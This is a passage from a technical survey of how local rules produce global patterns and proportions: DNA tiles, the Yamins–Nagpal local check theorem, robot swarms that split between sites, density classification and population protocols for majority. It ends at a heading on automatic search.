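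In a newer design, wrongly attached tiles can be replaced. *A thermodynamically favoured molecular computer* (Stérin, Eshra and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that starts with a long DNA strand with a row of distinct binding positions. Several types of tile compete for each position. Mismatched neighbors bind less strongly, so other tiles eventually replace them, and the correct answer is the most stable arrangement. With four positions, the yield averaged about 95% over ten programs after three hours of cooling. A version with 25 positions added two 25-bit numbers, and a harder example took up to 14 hours. The system only computes, and the strand fixes its length in advance, but it needs neither the extra proofreading tiles nor the narrow temperature range of the 2019 experiments.

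### Where the information about the shape sits

Each of the thousand Kilobots stores the same picture of the target shape. This is wasteful, but it makes the robots interchangeable, and a new shape requires only a new broadcast. However, each robot needs a processor, a memory and a way to find its coordinates. DNA tiles need none of these, because the mix of tile types determines the shape, so a new shape requires a different mix.

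A shape needs fewer kinds of parts when it can use the same part repeatedly. Agrawal, Bohlin and Louis (2026), in *How symmetry and complexity shape three-dimensional programmable self-assembly*, compare designs in which every part has its own place, as in a jigsaw puzzle, with designs that use a few parts many times. They simulate cubes that bind face to face. A square of four cubes takes less information to specify than a straight rod of four, although the two shapes have the same symmetry. Identical cubes that each bind on two adjacent faces close into a square and stop growing, whereas identical cubes that bind on opposite faces form an endless rod, so a rod of four needs special parts to stop its growth. When the researchers drew rules at random, the chance of getting a given shape fell roughly exponentially with the information it required, so a random search for local rules will mostly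 produce simple shapes.

Reusing parts also causes practical problems. When Woods and colleagues used the same tile types in different rows of their tubes, where the logic allowed it, growth failed, so they went back to separate types for each row.

Some of the information can also go into the seed. In theory, one fixed set of tiles could build any shape if the seed carried the instructions. Or it can go into the laboratory procedure. *Optimal Staged Self-Assembly of General Shapes* (2015) considers a chemist who mixes tiles in separate containers and combines the results in stages. With $t$ types of tile and $b$ containers, a shape of complexity $K$ needs at least on the order of

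$$\frac{K - t\log t - tb}{b^2}$$

stages. A chemist with few types of tile can still make a complicated shape by following a longer schedule, and then much of the shape's description is in the schedule.

With all of these methods, the designer can handle a more complicated shape by using more types of tile, a longer program or a larger scale. When the agents' memory and range of view are fixed, the designer doesn't have these options, and there are some patterns that no local rule can produce.

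## A compiler for patterns along a line, and the patterns it cannot make

Yamins and Nagpal worked out exactly which patterns a local rule can produce in a row of identical agents. The rules their compiler outputs work whatever states the agents start in. Their natural example was the fruit fly embryo, where cells with the same genetic program form stripes of gene activity along the body within hours of fertilization.

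### Agents in a row

Each agent is in one of $m$ states, can tell left from right, and sees the states of the agents up to $r$ places away on either side, where $r$ is its radius. Agents near an end of the row can see that the row stops, so they may behave differently from the others. All agents use the same look-up table. They do not move, and none join or leave.

The agents may update one at a time, all together or in any mixture, as long as every agent keeps getting turns.

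A pattern is a set of rows that count as correct. The repeating pattern 1000 contains the rows 1000, 10001000, 100010001000 and so on. The half-and-half pattern contains every row of $n$ ones followed by $n$ zeros, such as 10, 1100 and 111000.

A local rule is a robust solution to a pattern if it brings the row to a correct arrangement and leaves it there, from every starting arrangement and under every permitted order of updates. This applies only to lengths at which a correct row exists, since no rule can arrange seven agents into whole repeats of 1000. A robust solution also repairs damage, because a damaged row is just another starting arrangement. *Self-stabilisation of Cellular Automata on Tilings* (Fatès, Taati and Marcovici, 2021) traces this property, called self-stabilization, to Edsger Dijkstra's work in the 1970s.

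### Why the agents must be able to check the result

A row stops changing only when the rule leaves every agent's state unchanged, and each agent applies the rule only to its own neighborhood. So the agents must be able to recognize a finished pattern from local views.

Yamins and Nagpal call this a local check scheme. It is a list of accepted neighborhoods of some radius $r$ that meets two conditions at every length for which the pattern exists:

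1. If every agent in a row has an accepted neighborhood, the row is correct.
2. In at least one correct row, every agent has an accepted neighborhood.

Any robust solution of radius $r$ provides such a list. The accepted neighborhoods are those in which the rule leaves the central agent's state unchanged. If every agent in a row has an accepted neighborhood, the row never changes. But the rule brings every row to a correct one, so this row must already be correct, which is the first condition. The second condition holds because the rule takes any row of the right length to a correct row that no longer changes, and every agent in that row has an accepted neighborhood. A pattern with no local check scheme of radius $r$ therefore has no robust solution of radius $r$.

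Consider the pattern 1000 with two states and a radius of 1. The only correct row of eight is 10001000. With a hat over the agent whose view it is, the neighborhoods in that row are

$$\hat{1}0,\quad 1\hat{0}0,\quad 0\hat{0}0,\quad 0\hat{0}1,\quad 0\hat{1}0,\quad 0\hat{0}.$$

The first and last neighborhoods are the shorter views at the two ends. The scheme has to accept all six. But the row 10000000 contains only neighborhoods on this list, so its agents would all keep their states and the row would stay wrong forever.

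A radius of 2 is enough. The accepted neighborhoods are then

$$\hat{1}00,\quad 1\hat{0}00,\quad 10\hat{0}01,\quad 00\hat{0}10,\quad 00\hat{1}00,\quad 01\hat{0}00,\quad 10\hat{0}0,\quad 00\hat{0}.$$

A row that passes must begin with 100, because the list has only one view for the left end. The second agent's view requires the fourth state to be 0. The third agent's view then requires the row either to end after the fourth agent or to have a 1 as its fifth state. If the fifth state is a 1, the same reasoning starts again from there. Every repeating pattern has a check scheme like this, with a radius of at most half the length of the repeated unit.

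### Why no local rule can make half ones and half zeros

Compare the correct row 11110000 with the incorrect row 11111000. At radius 1, both contain the same six neighborhoods:

$$\hat{1}1,\quad 1\hat{1}1,\quad 1\hat{1}0,\quad 1\hat{0}0,\quad 0\hat{0}0,\quad 0\hat{0}.$$

The first row is the only correct one of length eight, so a check scheme would have to accept all six. It would then accept the second row too.

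A larger radius only makes the failure appear in longer rows. For any radius $r$, take a correct row with at least $2r+2$ ones and as many zeros, and change the first zero to a one. An agent sees at most $2r+1$ places, including its own, and both runs are still at least that long, so no agent can see both the border and an end of the row. Each view therefore contains only ones, only zeros, or the border at some position, and all of these views also occur in the correct row. The new row passes the check but has two more ones than zeros. For example, agents that see ten places each way can fail in a row of 44. Yamins and Nagpal shorten the run of zeros instead, which has the same effect.

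So the half-and-half pattern has no local check scheme of any finite radius, and no robust solution. In *Tutorial Notes* (2007), Yamins extends the result to every nontrivial pattern that places a change at a fixed fraction of the row, such as a single marked agent in the exact middle. Finding the middle is a counting problem, and other groups face a similar difficulty when they must set or measure a proportion.

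### A moving front of correct states

Local checking is also sufficient. Yamins and Nagpal prove this by building a rule from the check scheme. They begin with patterns such as 1000, in which a correct stretch can continue in only one way. Each agent looks to its left, up to twice the radius of the check. If the states there form a correct stretch, the agent adopts the one state that can follow; otherwise it does nothing. The leftmost agent always adopts 1.

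Suppose eight agents start as 10010001. The first three are correct, and the fourth should be a 0. Only three changes are needed:

$$10010001 \to 10000001 \to 10001001 \to 10001000.$$

The starting row had a 1000 in the middle, but it began one place too early and lasted only until the front of correct states reached it. Once the first $j$ agents are correct, they never change again, and the next agent is guaranteed a turn to update. The front therefore reaches the right end of the row under any permitted order of updates.

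### Backtracking when the pattern allows a choice

Some patterns can continue in more than one way. One example is any number of 100s followed by any number of 1000s. After an opening 100, the next state could be 1, which starts a new unit, or 0, which turns the first unit into a 1000. The right choice depends on the length of the row, which the agent cannot see.

The agents therefore search. The rule tries the smaller state first, so it begins with a 1000, after which the pattern allows only more 1000s. With 22 agents and no useful structure at the start, the search goes as follows:

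| Attempt | Units from left to right | Agents left over |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | five 1000s | 2 |
| 2 | one 100, four 1000s | 3 |
| 3 | two 100s, four 1000s | 0 |

When the first attempt fails at the right end, a signal travels back left. It passes every agent that had no alternative state and stops at the fourth agent, which could have been 1 instead of 0. That agent changes its 0 to 1, and a new front moves right. After the second failure, the signal stops at the seventh agent.

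The signals are extra states that do not appear in the finished pattern. One marks the front moving right and another marks the signal moving left. Each of the $m$ ordinary states also has a marker, which prevents timing errors. Suppose the fifth agent holds the left-moving signal and finds that the fourth, now at 0, has an untried option. The fifth agent switches to the marker for 0. The fourth agent moves to its next option only while its own state matches that marker, so it changes to 1 and then stays there, however many turns it gets. When the fifth agent detects that the fourth agent's state no longer matches the marker, it starts the new front.

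Yamins and Nagpal describe the result as a self-organizing Turing machine. A Turing machine is an idealized computer with a head that moves along a tape, reading and writing one cell at a time. Here the agents are the tape, and the head is a marker they pass along. A disordered row can produce several heads at once, but the leftmost one eventually overwrites the others.

The construction leads to the main theorem, that a pattern has a robust solution if and only if it has a local check scheme of some finite radius. If the smallest such radius is $c$, there is a robust solution with radius $2c+2$ and $m+2$ extra states. For the combined pattern, a check of radius 3 works, so the construction needs agents that see eight places each way and have six states in all. Agents can do without the extra states if they see a further $2c+3$ places, because short sequences of ordinary states that never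 occur in the finished pattern can then serve as markers.

If no correct row of the given length exists, the agents search forever.

### How long the search takes

The theorem guarantees that the agents finish but puts no limit on how long they take. For a repeating pattern such as 1000, Yamins calculates that the time grows in proportion to the length of the row. For patterns with more choices, the time can grow as a higher power of the length, or exponentially.

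The basic rule spends much of that time on attempts that cannot work. Suppose a pattern consists of units of length 6, then 10, then 15. Once the front has moved on to the 10s, it can fill the remaining space only if the length of that space is a multiple of 5, because every combination of 10s and 15s is. When it isn't, the basic rule still tries all of those combinations before it goes back to add a 6.

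In Yamins's faster rule, the returning signal writes correct units from the right end as it travels. Wherever a choice is possible, an agent can then compare the stretches on its left and right and calculate from the misfit whether a different choice could help. If not, the signal moves on. This rule solves every locally checkable pattern in time proportional to the length of the row, but it needs a larger radius.

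Some patterns allow faster repairs. If a pattern can mix units of length 4 and 9 in any order, a stretch of 4s might leave two places that no unit fits. Agents can replace four of the 4s and the two leftover places, 18 places in all, with two 9s. They can make repairs like this in many parts of the row at once, without sending a signal to the end.

### Trading memory for viewing distance

Agents with a short sensing range can compensate by having more states. The repeating pattern 1000 needs a check of radius 2 when agents have two states. With four states, the pattern 1234 carries the same information, and a radius of 1 is enough because each position in the repeating unit has a different state.

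The exchange also works the other way. Suppose agents must number themselves from 0 to 7, over and over along the row. With eight states, each agent can check its number by looking at the agent to its left. Agents with only two states can instead form a de Bruijn sequence, in which every possible window of a given length occurs exactly once if the sequence wraps around. The sequence 10100011 does this for windows of three:

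| Window | 101 | 010 | 100 | 000 | 001 | 011 | 111 | 110 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |

An agent that reads three neighboring states can therefore tell its position in the unit, even though each state is a single bit. It must read four to check that the sequence continues correctly. In general, a window of $k$ agents with $m$ possible states each can distinguish $m^k$ positions, so ten neighboring two-state agents can encode any of 1,024 positions.

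To reduce the radius, Yamins and Nagpal have each agent store copies of the states of agents farther away. A repeating pattern of a 1 followed by eight 0s needs a radius of 4 with two states, so each check covers nine places. If each agent stores three bits, for its own place and the places three to its left and three to its right, then an agent and its two immediate neighbors hold all nine bits between them. A radius of 1 is then enough, but each agent needs eight states. Agents with limited sight can therefore make any locally checkable pattern if they have enough memory. They still cannot make the half-and-half pattern, because no finite radius is large enough to check it.

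### From sample rows to a local rule

The designer still has to describe the pattern. Listing accepted neighborhoods by hand is laborious, so the compiler of Yamins and Nagpal starts from examples. It takes a few sample rows, a feature radius, and a limit on how far the agents can see, and works in three steps:

1. Collect every neighborhood of the feature radius that occurs in the samples, and accept only those.
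2. If the check's radius is too large for the agents, exchange some of it for extra states.
3. Build the local rule from the check scheme, with its front and backtracking signals.

Given the samples 100100, 10001000 and 1001000 and a feature radius of 3, the compiler produces a rule for the combined pattern of 100s and 1000s.

The result depends heavily on the feature radius. Given the single sample 100000010000001000000 and a radius of 4, the compiler reproduces the intended repeat, a 1 and six 0s. With a radius of 2, it accepts any row that begins with 1 and has at least four 0s after every 1. Given the sample 11110000 and a radius of 1, it would produce a rule that makes at least two 1s followed by at least two 0s, with the position of the border depending on the starting arrangement. The compiler would not report an error, because a list of neighborhoods always describes some locally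 checkable pattern, even if that pattern is looser than the one the designer intended.

Yamins also sketched a compiler that takes formulas of first-order logic as input. These formulas can describe exactly the same patterns as check schemes, but Yamins was not sure they would be easier to write.

### Memory that grows with the row

The half-and-half pattern becomes possible if each agent can store numbers as large as the length of the row. The leftmost agent sets its left count to 0, and every other agent sets its left count to one more than its left neighbor's. A right count works the same way from the other end. An agent shows 1 if its left count is smaller than its right count, and 0 otherwise. In a row of eight, the fourth agent has counts of 3 and 4 and shows 1, while the fifth has 4 and 3 and shows 0. Correct counts spread along the row from each end, so the rule works from any start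 with a radius of 1. A row of 1,000 needs two ten-bit counts per agent, and each doubling of the row adds two bits per agent.

A fixed amount of hidden memory would not be enough, even if the designer cared only about the ones and zeros that the agents show. Yamins represents a check scheme as a network in which each accepted neighborhood has arrows to the neighborhoods that can follow it, so a row that passes the check is a route through the network. With fixed memory and radius, the network is finite, so in a long enough run of ones the route must pass through the same neighborhood twice, which creates a loop. Following the loop two more times adds an even number of ones and no zeros, and the longer row still passes the check.

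The counts use close to the minimum amount of memory. *Optimal Space Lower Bound for Deterministic Self-Stabilizing Leader Election Algorithms* (2019) cites a proof by Dolev and colleagues that agents need on the order of $\log n$ bits each to find the center of a network of $n$ agents, if they must stop changing once they have found it. This requirement can increase the memory needed. For the related task of electing a single leader on a ring, the same paper describes a method that lets the agents keep changing and needs only on the order of $\log\log n$ bits each, though a constant number of bits is not enough.

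### Networks and grids

The proof that a robust solution requires a local check does not depend on the agents standing in a line, so it applies to any network. *Introduction to local certification* (Feuilloley, 2019) gives an example in which agents must accept if they form a line and raise an alarm if they form a ring. An agent with two neighbors cannot tell whether it is in a ring or in the middle of a line. If each agent also holds a label that is supposed to give its distance from one end of the line, the agents can detect a ring however it is labeled. The agent with the smallest label in a ring has two neighbors, so one of them should have a smaller label, but neither does.

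Labels can also make counting checkable on any connected network. They describe a tree that links all the agents, and each agent stores the number of ones in its branch. Each agent checks that its number equals the sum of its children's numbers, plus one if it is a 1. The agent at the root then has the total, and with a second count of all the agents it can check that exactly half are ones. The labels need on the order of $\log n$ bits. In a result that resembles the theorem for lines, Feuilloley reports that the memory needed to check a task is also enough, up to a constant factor, for a rule that completes the task from any start and then stops. The known general construction takes exponential time.

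It is harder to find a practical rule for a grid than for a line. Yamins and Nagpal expected to replace the moving head with waves that cross the whole space, and in *Engineering Self-Organizing Multi-Agent Systems*, Nagpal, Yu and Yamins describe a demonstration that compiled two-dimensional patterns specified by users. But a wave needs a starting point, and the infinite grid that Fatès and colleagues study has no edges or corners to provide one. They looked for a rule that repairs damage to a limited area, and found a general method in one dimension but not in two.

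Their main example is coloring the grid so that no two adjacent cells match, which each cell can check by looking at its four neighbors. With five or more colors, a cell always has a color available that none of its neighbors is using, and damage disappears in time proportional to its width. With four colors, the best rule they found takes time proportional to the square of the width. With three, they found no rule at all. Fixing a single clash between two cells in a three-colored grid may require changes arbitrarily far away, and the cells cannot determine how far from what is near the clash. For some other local constraints, they prove that any rule needs more than polynomial time, unless P = NP. Random choices help in some cases. With five or more colors, they reduce the repair time from proportional to the width to proportional to its logarithm.

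## Groups that must set or measure a proportion

No local rule with fixed memory and sight can arrange a row of agents into half ones and half zeros, a pattern that requires an exact count and every agent in the right place. But robots that never count anything can split themselves between two buildings they are guarding, with about 70% at one and 30% at the other, if it does not matter which robots go where. A group may instead have to measure a proportion, for example to work out which of two votes is ahead. Some agents cannot do this, while others need only four states of memory.

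### Two leaving rates that produce a 70:30 split

Suppose 100 robots move back and forth between two sites. In each minute a robot at site 1 leaves with probability $k_1$, and a robot at site 2 leaves with probability $k_2$. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the average numbers of robots at the two sites, then

$$\frac{dx_1}{dt} = -k_1 x_1 + k_2 x_2.$$

This rate equation tracks the average number of robots at each site, rather than individual robots. The averages stop changing when $k_1 x_1 = k_2 x_2$, because equal numbers of robots then leave each site. To keep 70 robots at site 1 and 30 at site 2, the leaving rates $k_1$ and $k_2$ must therefore be in the ratio 3 to 7. The designer could choose 0.03 and 0.07 per minute, in which case an average of 2.1 robots would leave each site every minute.

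The compiler here is a line of algebra that converts a ratio into two probabilities. Each robot needs only a source of random numbers and a way to recognize which site it is at. If all 100 robots start at site 1, the average number there falls to 81 after ten minutes and 71.5 after thirty. The group approaches the same 70:30 split from any other start. If twenty robots break down, the other eighty drift toward 56 at site 1 and 24 at site 2 without detecting the loss.

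*Bio-Inspired Group Behaviors for the Deployment of a Swarm of Robots* (Berman, Halász and colleagues, 2007) adapts a model of ants moving to a new nest so that robots split between two sites in a chosen ratio. In the original model, ants that have found a site recruit others to it, switching to a faster method of recruiting once enough of them are there, and the whole colony ends up at the better site. The researchers added terms that let robots committed to either site switch to the other, and solved for switching rates that made the chosen ratio the only equilibrium. They then converted the group's rates into probabilities for individual robots. In a simulation with 208 active robots and a target ratio of 1.25 to 1, the split settled close to the target.

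To save computing time, that simulation used a central program to draw the time of each switch and pick the robot that made it, though the researchers note that robots could make equivalent draws themselves. The simulation also omitted collision avoidance and any method for a robot to estimate how many others had reached a site.

### An average without an exact count

Each of the 100 robots spends 70% of its time at site 1 in the long run, independently of the rest. The number there at any moment therefore behaves like the number of heads in 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. Its standard deviation is

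$$\sqrt{100 \times 0.7 \times 0.3} \approx 4.6.$$

The design guarantees only the average count. The count lies between 66 and 74 about two-thirds of the time and is exactly 70 only about 9% of the time.

Larger swarms come closer to the target in relative terms. With 10,000 robots, the standard deviation is 46 robots, or less than 0.5% of the swarm. In Berman and colleagues' simulations, the standard deviation was under 15% of the mean with 52 active robots and under 4% with 832.

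The robots also never stop traveling. Even when the split is perfect, about four of them set out every minute, in equal numbers each way. If each trip takes two minutes, nearly eight robots are on the road at any time, and the sites hold about 65 and 28. The ratio is still correct, but both sites have fewer robots than intended. In the simulation with 208 robots, Berman and colleagues found a similar shortfall of about 2%, and suggested using the traveling robots to patrol the area between the sites.

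If a designer cuts both rates to a tenth, fewer than one robot will be in transit on average, but the swarm will take ten times as long to reach the split or to restore it after a loss. Slower switching does not narrow the spread of 4.6, which depends on the ratio of the rates, not their size. The robots could also stop switching after an hour. That would end the trips, but it would freeze the split at that moment, including any error, and the swarm would not correct for later losses.

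### Robots that respond to crowding

Robots that sense how crowded a place is can correct errors in how the swarm is split. Hindes, Stantchev and colleagues (2025), in *Target-density formation in swarms with stochastic sensing and dynamics*, divide an area into patches and give every agent the target density for each patch. At random times, an agent estimates the density of its own patch and one neighboring patch, and it moves if the neighbor seems further below target. When collisions have no effect and the target is fairly even, a formula gives the error that remains in a very large swarm. The mean squared error settles at about 6% of the target's variance if the error in comparing two patches is typically half the average patch density, and at about 0.35% if it is typically a tenth. In a swarm of limited size, better sensors eventually stop helping, because the number of agents limits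 how small the error can get.

A user may also want more than one split. *Global-to-Local Design for Self-Organized Task Allocation in Swarms* (Valentini, Hamann and Dorigo, 2022) lets the user specify a probability distribution over splits. For a guarded building, the distribution could peak at 80% of the robots inside for the day and at 30% for the night. Robots that switch independently at fixed rates cannot produce two peaks, because their count always clusters around one value. The method instead mixes robots that follow different ready-made rules, in proportions that make the swarm approximate the requested distribution. According to Nanowerk's *Teaching robots to be team players with nature* (2022), the designer gives up programming individual robots and works only with rules whose combined effects are already understood. The researchers had not yet demonstrated the method beyond task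 allocation.

### Finding the majority on a ring

The best-known test of whether local rules can measure a proportion is the density classification task. An odd number of cells are arranged in a ring, each in state 0 or 1. All cells update at once, using the same rule, which depends only on a fixed number of neighbors. Every cell must eventually reach and stay in the state that most cells had at the start. The same rule has to work for every starting arrangement and every ring size.

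The finished arrangements are easy to check locally, since each cell only has to match its neighbors. Choosing between two of them is difficult because the correct choice depends on the starting arrangement, which the cells overwrite as they work.

The obvious rule, in which each cell adopts the majority state among itself and its two neighbors, fails on 111110000. Every cell already agrees with at least one neighbor, so no cell ever changes.

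Land and Belew proved in 1995 that no two-state rule is perfect. In *One Dimensional nary Density Classification Using Two Cellular Automaton Rules*, Chau, Siu and Yan extend the result to more than two states with a counting argument that begins by assuming a perfect rule exists.

A cell's state is its only memory, so the ring evolves from any later arrangement exactly as it would if it had started there. If ones were the majority at the start and zeros were the majority one step later, a perfect rule would then produce all zeros, which is the wrong result for the original arrangement. A perfect rule can therefore never change which state is in the majority.

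A perfect rule also cannot change the number of ones. If a rule of radius 1 turned some ring of five cells with three ones into a ring with four, it would fail on a larger ring made of 100 copies of those five cells followed by 101 zeros. The larger ring has 300 ones and 301 zeros, so zeros are in the majority. In the next step, each copy gains a one, while the run of zeros stays the same because a perfect rule must keep a cell at zero when its whole neighborhood is zero. Only the four cells beside the two seams between the copies and the zeros can behave differently. The ring then has about 400 ones among its 601 cells, so the majority has switched to ones, which cannot happen under a perfect rule. The same construction rules out any other gain or loss, with ones as the filler where necessary.

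But a rule that never changes the number of ones cannot turn 00001 into 00000, so no perfect rule exists.

Bušić, Fatès and colleagues (2011) use a similar argument in *Density classification on infinite lattices and trees* to show that random rules cannot solve the task perfectly either. If a random rule has any chance of changing the count on a small ring, it has some chance of reversing the majority on a suitable larger one, so it cannot be right with probability 1 on every ring.

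The obstacle is specific to majorities. In the parity task, the cells must all end at 1 if the number of ones is odd and at 0 if it is even. *A sequential solution to the density classification task using an intermediate alphabet* (2024) notes that a single rule of radius 4 solves this task. A parity rule can remove ones two at a time without changing the answer, but a majority rule cannot remove any.

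### How often imperfect rules are right

Gács, Kurdyumov and Levin devised the standard hand-made rule for a different problem. A cell at 0 takes a majority vote among itself and two cells on its left, and a cell at 1 does the same with two cells on its right. On rings of 149 cells whose starting states come from fair coin tosses, the rule is right 81.5% of the time and takes 86 steps on average, according to *Simply modified GKL density classifiers that reach consensus faster* (2019).

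*Density Classification Quality of the Traffic-majority Rules* (Redeker, 2014) gives a figure of 97% for the same rule and ring size. The figures differ because the starting states were drawn differently. Coin tosses mostly produce starts in which the majority leads by a dozen cells or fewer. Redeker's method makes every number of ones equally likely, so many starts have a large majority and are easy to classify. A success rate for this task therefore means little unless the distribution of starts is also known.

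Researchers also evolved rules by computer, keeping the best performers and varying them. The early rules were right about 80% of the time, and by 1998 the best rule was right on 86.0% of starting states set by coin toss. Wolz and de Oliveira, in *Very Effective Evolutionary Techniques for Searching Cellular Automata Rule Spaces*, later found a few thousand rules that beat the previous best. *Communication Heterogeneity and Collective Consensus in Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) describes evolved rules as producing patterns that move around the ring, carrying estimates of the local density that are compared when the patterns meet.

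### Two rules in sequence, or a random mixture

In *Solution of the Density Classification Problem with Two Cellular Automata Rules* (1997), Fukś showed that two simple rules together can solve this problem, although no single rule can. The first, the traffic rule, treats each 1 as a car that moves one place to the right if that place is empty. The second is the local majority rule, which fails on its own.

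On the ring 111110000, three steps of the traffic rule give

$$111110000 \to 111101000 \to 111010100 \to 110101010,$$

and four steps of the majority rule finish the job:

$$110101010 \to 111010101 \to 111101011 \to 111110111 \to 111111111.$$

The traffic rule keeps the number of ones fixed and spreads them out. After enough steps, no two adjacent cells are both in the minority state, so the only adjacent matching pairs are in the majority state. Under the majority rule, those pairs then grow until they fill the ring. For a ring of $n$ cells, $\lfloor (n-2)/2 \rfloor$ steps of the traffic rule followed by $\lfloor (n-1)/2 \rfloor$ steps of the majority rule are always enough.

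This does not contradict the impossibility proof, because the cells rely on more than local information. They all need a shared clock to change rules at the same moment, and that moment depends on the size of the ring, so no cell could work it out from its own neighborhood. Redeker calls such a method a weak solution, since someone has to adjust it to each ring size.

Changing what counts as an answer also makes the problem solvable. Capcarrère, Sipper and Tomassini used the traffic rule alone and read the result from the surviving pairs, where 11 means a majority of ones and 00 a majority of zeros. This result is always correct, but a cell in a stretch of alternating states has no such pair in its neighborhood, so the majority can't be determined from that cell's local information.

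Nazim Fatès removed the need for a clock in *Stochastic Cellular Automata Solve the Density Classification Problem with an Arbitrary Precision*. At every step each cell applies the majority rule with a small probability $\eta$ and the traffic rule otherwise. Traffic steps usually eliminate the minority's pairs before the rare majority steps can enlarge them. Lowering $\eta$ can make the chance of error on a given ring as small as desired, though never zero, but it also slows the process. *Density Classification with Non-Unitary Quantum Cellular Automata* (2024) reports that the mixture can exceed 90% accuracy in a time roughly proportional to the size of the ring. Redeker suspected, without a proof, that $\eta$ has to shrink as rings grow, which would make this a weak solution too.

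A rule can also appear to perform better when the worst starting configurations are excluded. On an infinite square grid where each cell starts at 1 with probability $p$, the task is to bring every cell to 1 if $p$ is above one half and to 0 if it is below. Bušić and colleagues prove that a majority vote among a cell, its northern neighbor and its eastern neighbor does this. On a random starting grid, all islands of the minority state are finite, and the asymmetric vote erodes them from one corner. A symmetric vote that includes all four neighbors fails because a two-by-two block of matching cells never changes. The impossibility proof still holds on finite grids whose edges wrap around, where a rule must work from every starting configuration.

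### Three votes against two

Agents that meet in pairs can find an exact majority with very little memory. In a population protocol, the agents have a fixed number of states and no identities, and both agents in a pair can change state each time they meet. The model suits molecules in a well-mixed liquid, or cheap sensors attached to things that move around.

Rybicki, Solnerzik and colleagues (2025), in *Space-efficient population protocols for exact majority on general graphs*, credit Bénézit and colleagues with a protocol that needs four states. An agent holds a strong vote, A or B, or a weak one, a or b. Everyone starts with a strong vote. When any two agents can meet, three rules are enough:

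- A and B become a and b.
- A and b become A and a.
- B and a become B and b.

Here is one possible run with three A votes and two B votes.

| Agents that meet | States of agents 1 to 5 afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | A, A, A, B, B |
| 1 and 4 | a, A, A, b, B |
| 1 and 5 | b, A, A, b, B |
| 2 and 5 | b, a, A, b, b |
| 3 and 1 | a, a, A, b, b |
| 3 and 4 | a, a, A, a, b |
| 3 and 5 | a, a, A, a, a |

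Strong votes disappear only in opposing pairs, so the number of A votes minus the number of B votes stays at 1. At least one A therefore always remains, and once the last B has gone, an A can convert every b it meets. If meetings are random, the group settles on the right answer with probability 1. With equal numbers of A and B, the strong votes would all cancel and leave a mixture of a and b, so handling ties requires a slightly larger protocol.

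After the second meeting in the table, three of the five agents favor B. On the ring, the group could not recover from such a reversal, because the cells' single bits are both their current answers and the group's only record of the original votes. Here the two extra states separate those functions, so the weak votes can change repeatedly while the strong votes preserve the margin.

Rybicki and colleagues point out that a four-state protocol works on any connected network, including a ring, so the shape of the network does not explain the difference. Agents that meet only their neighbors must also pass strong votes along so that opposing ones eventually meet.

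A designer who must keep to two states can change which agents each agent sees. Balbi, Perrot and colleagues (2026) studied one such network in *Non-trivial automata networks do exist that solve the global majority problem*. The first agent takes a majority vote of the whole group, and every other agent copies the one before it, so the correct answer travels down the chain. This is hardly a local design, because the first agent must see everyone. The researchers do not know whether the majority rule can solve the task on networks of every size if each agent sees only a bounded number of others.

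### Which questions a population can answer

Angluin, Aspnes and colleagues, in *The Computational Power of Population Protocols*, determined exactly which yes-or-no questions about the starting counts such agents can answer, if any two of them can meet. The questions are those that combine, using "and", "or" and "not", tests of two kinds:

$$a_1 x_1 + \dots + a_k x_k \ge c \qquad \text{and} \qquad a_1 x_1 + \dots + a_k x_k \equiv c \pmod m.$$

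Here $x_1, \dots, x_k$ are the numbers of agents that start with each input, and the other letters are fixed whole numbers. The first kind compares a weighted sum with a threshold, and the second checks a remainder.

Agents can test whether a count reaches a threshold by moving up through levels. To find out whether at least three agents have a fever, those with a fever start at level 1 and the rest at level 0. When two agents meet at the same level, 1 or 2, one of them moves up a level. If three agents start at level 1, the first meeting between two of them leaves the three at levels 1, 1 and 2. The two at level 1 then meet, which gives 1, 2 and 2, and a meeting between the two at level 2 gives 1, 2 and 3. An agent at level 3 passes that level on to everyone it meets. If only two agents have a fever, they stop at levels 1 and 2.

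A population can also test for an exact 70:30 split, which robots with fixed leaving rates cannot maintain. Each agent at site 1 starts with the value 3, and each agent at site 2 starts with −7. When two agents meet, one takes the sum of their values and the other retires with a value of 0, or they share the sum evenly if it is too large for one to store. The total never changes, and it is zero only if the split is exact.

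No population protocol can determine whether a count is a prime, a square or a power of two, or whether one count is at most $\sqrt{2}$ times another. A program can write a protocol for every question on the permitted list. *Fast and Succinct Population Protocols for Presburger Arithmetic* (2022) describes the original construction, which takes the question as a formula and outputs the agents' rules. This construction is a global-to-local compiler, and researchers know exactly which questions it can handle.

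The agents can never tell that they have finished, because some may not have met anyone yet and the others cannot detect this. However, every agent is guaranteed to reach the right answer eventually and keep it.

### What communication, speed and recovery cost

For A and B to cancel, both agents must give up their strong votes at the same meeting. Angluin and colleagues show how important this is by weakening the contact between agents.

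| Type of contact | What the group can work out |
|---|---|
| Both agents read each other and update | All the threshold and remainder tests |
| The sender registers a contact but reads nothing | Counts up to a fixed limit, and remainders |
| The sender is unaware of the contact | Counts up to a fixed limit |
| The sender is unaware and messages may be late | Only whether each input is present |

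Only the first type lets the group compare two counts of any size. Agents that send messages can regain this ability if they are allowed to delay receiving new ones. An agent can then store another agent's state alongside its own and work out the result of their meeting by itself.

Four states are enough to determine the majority, but the process can be slow. If 501 of 1,001 agents start with A, a single strong A may be left near the end, with perhaps 500 agents still in state b. That agent takes part in about one meeting in 500 and has to meet each of the agents in state b by chance, which takes roughly 3.4 million meetings across the whole group.

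Faster protocols alternate two phases. Opposing votes first cancel, leaving blank agents. Each agent that still has a vote then copies it to a blank agent, which doubles the lead. A lead of one vote passes 500 after nine doublings. According to Rybicki and colleagues, the best such protocols need on the order of $n \log n$ meetings among $n$ agents, compared with $n^2 \log n$ for four-state protocols when the lead is a single vote. These faster protocols use on the order of $\log n$ states. Under some technical conditions, no protocol with a fixed number of states can come close to their speed.

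All of these protocols require the agents to start in the correct initial states. If a fault leaves the agents' working memory in an arbitrary condition, the surviving strong votes may no longer reflect the original ones. *Time- and Space-Optimal Silent Self-Stabilizing Exact Majority in Population Protocols* (2025) proves that no protocol can recover from every such condition unless the agents know their number, $n$. Even then, each agent needs on the order of $n$ states, whereas four are enough when the agents start correctly.

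## Local rules found by automatic search and training

Each compiler described so far depends on a known connection between one type of goal and one type of rule, such as the equation that turns a 70:30 split into two leaving rates. For most tasks, nobody has found such a connection. A designer can instead write a score for the group's behavior, have a computer simulate the group under many programs, and keep the program that scores best. Researchers used this method to evolve rules for the majority task on a ring. It suits almost any task that a simulator can represent, but it offers no guarantee and selects only for what the score measures.

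### Twelve modules and a race

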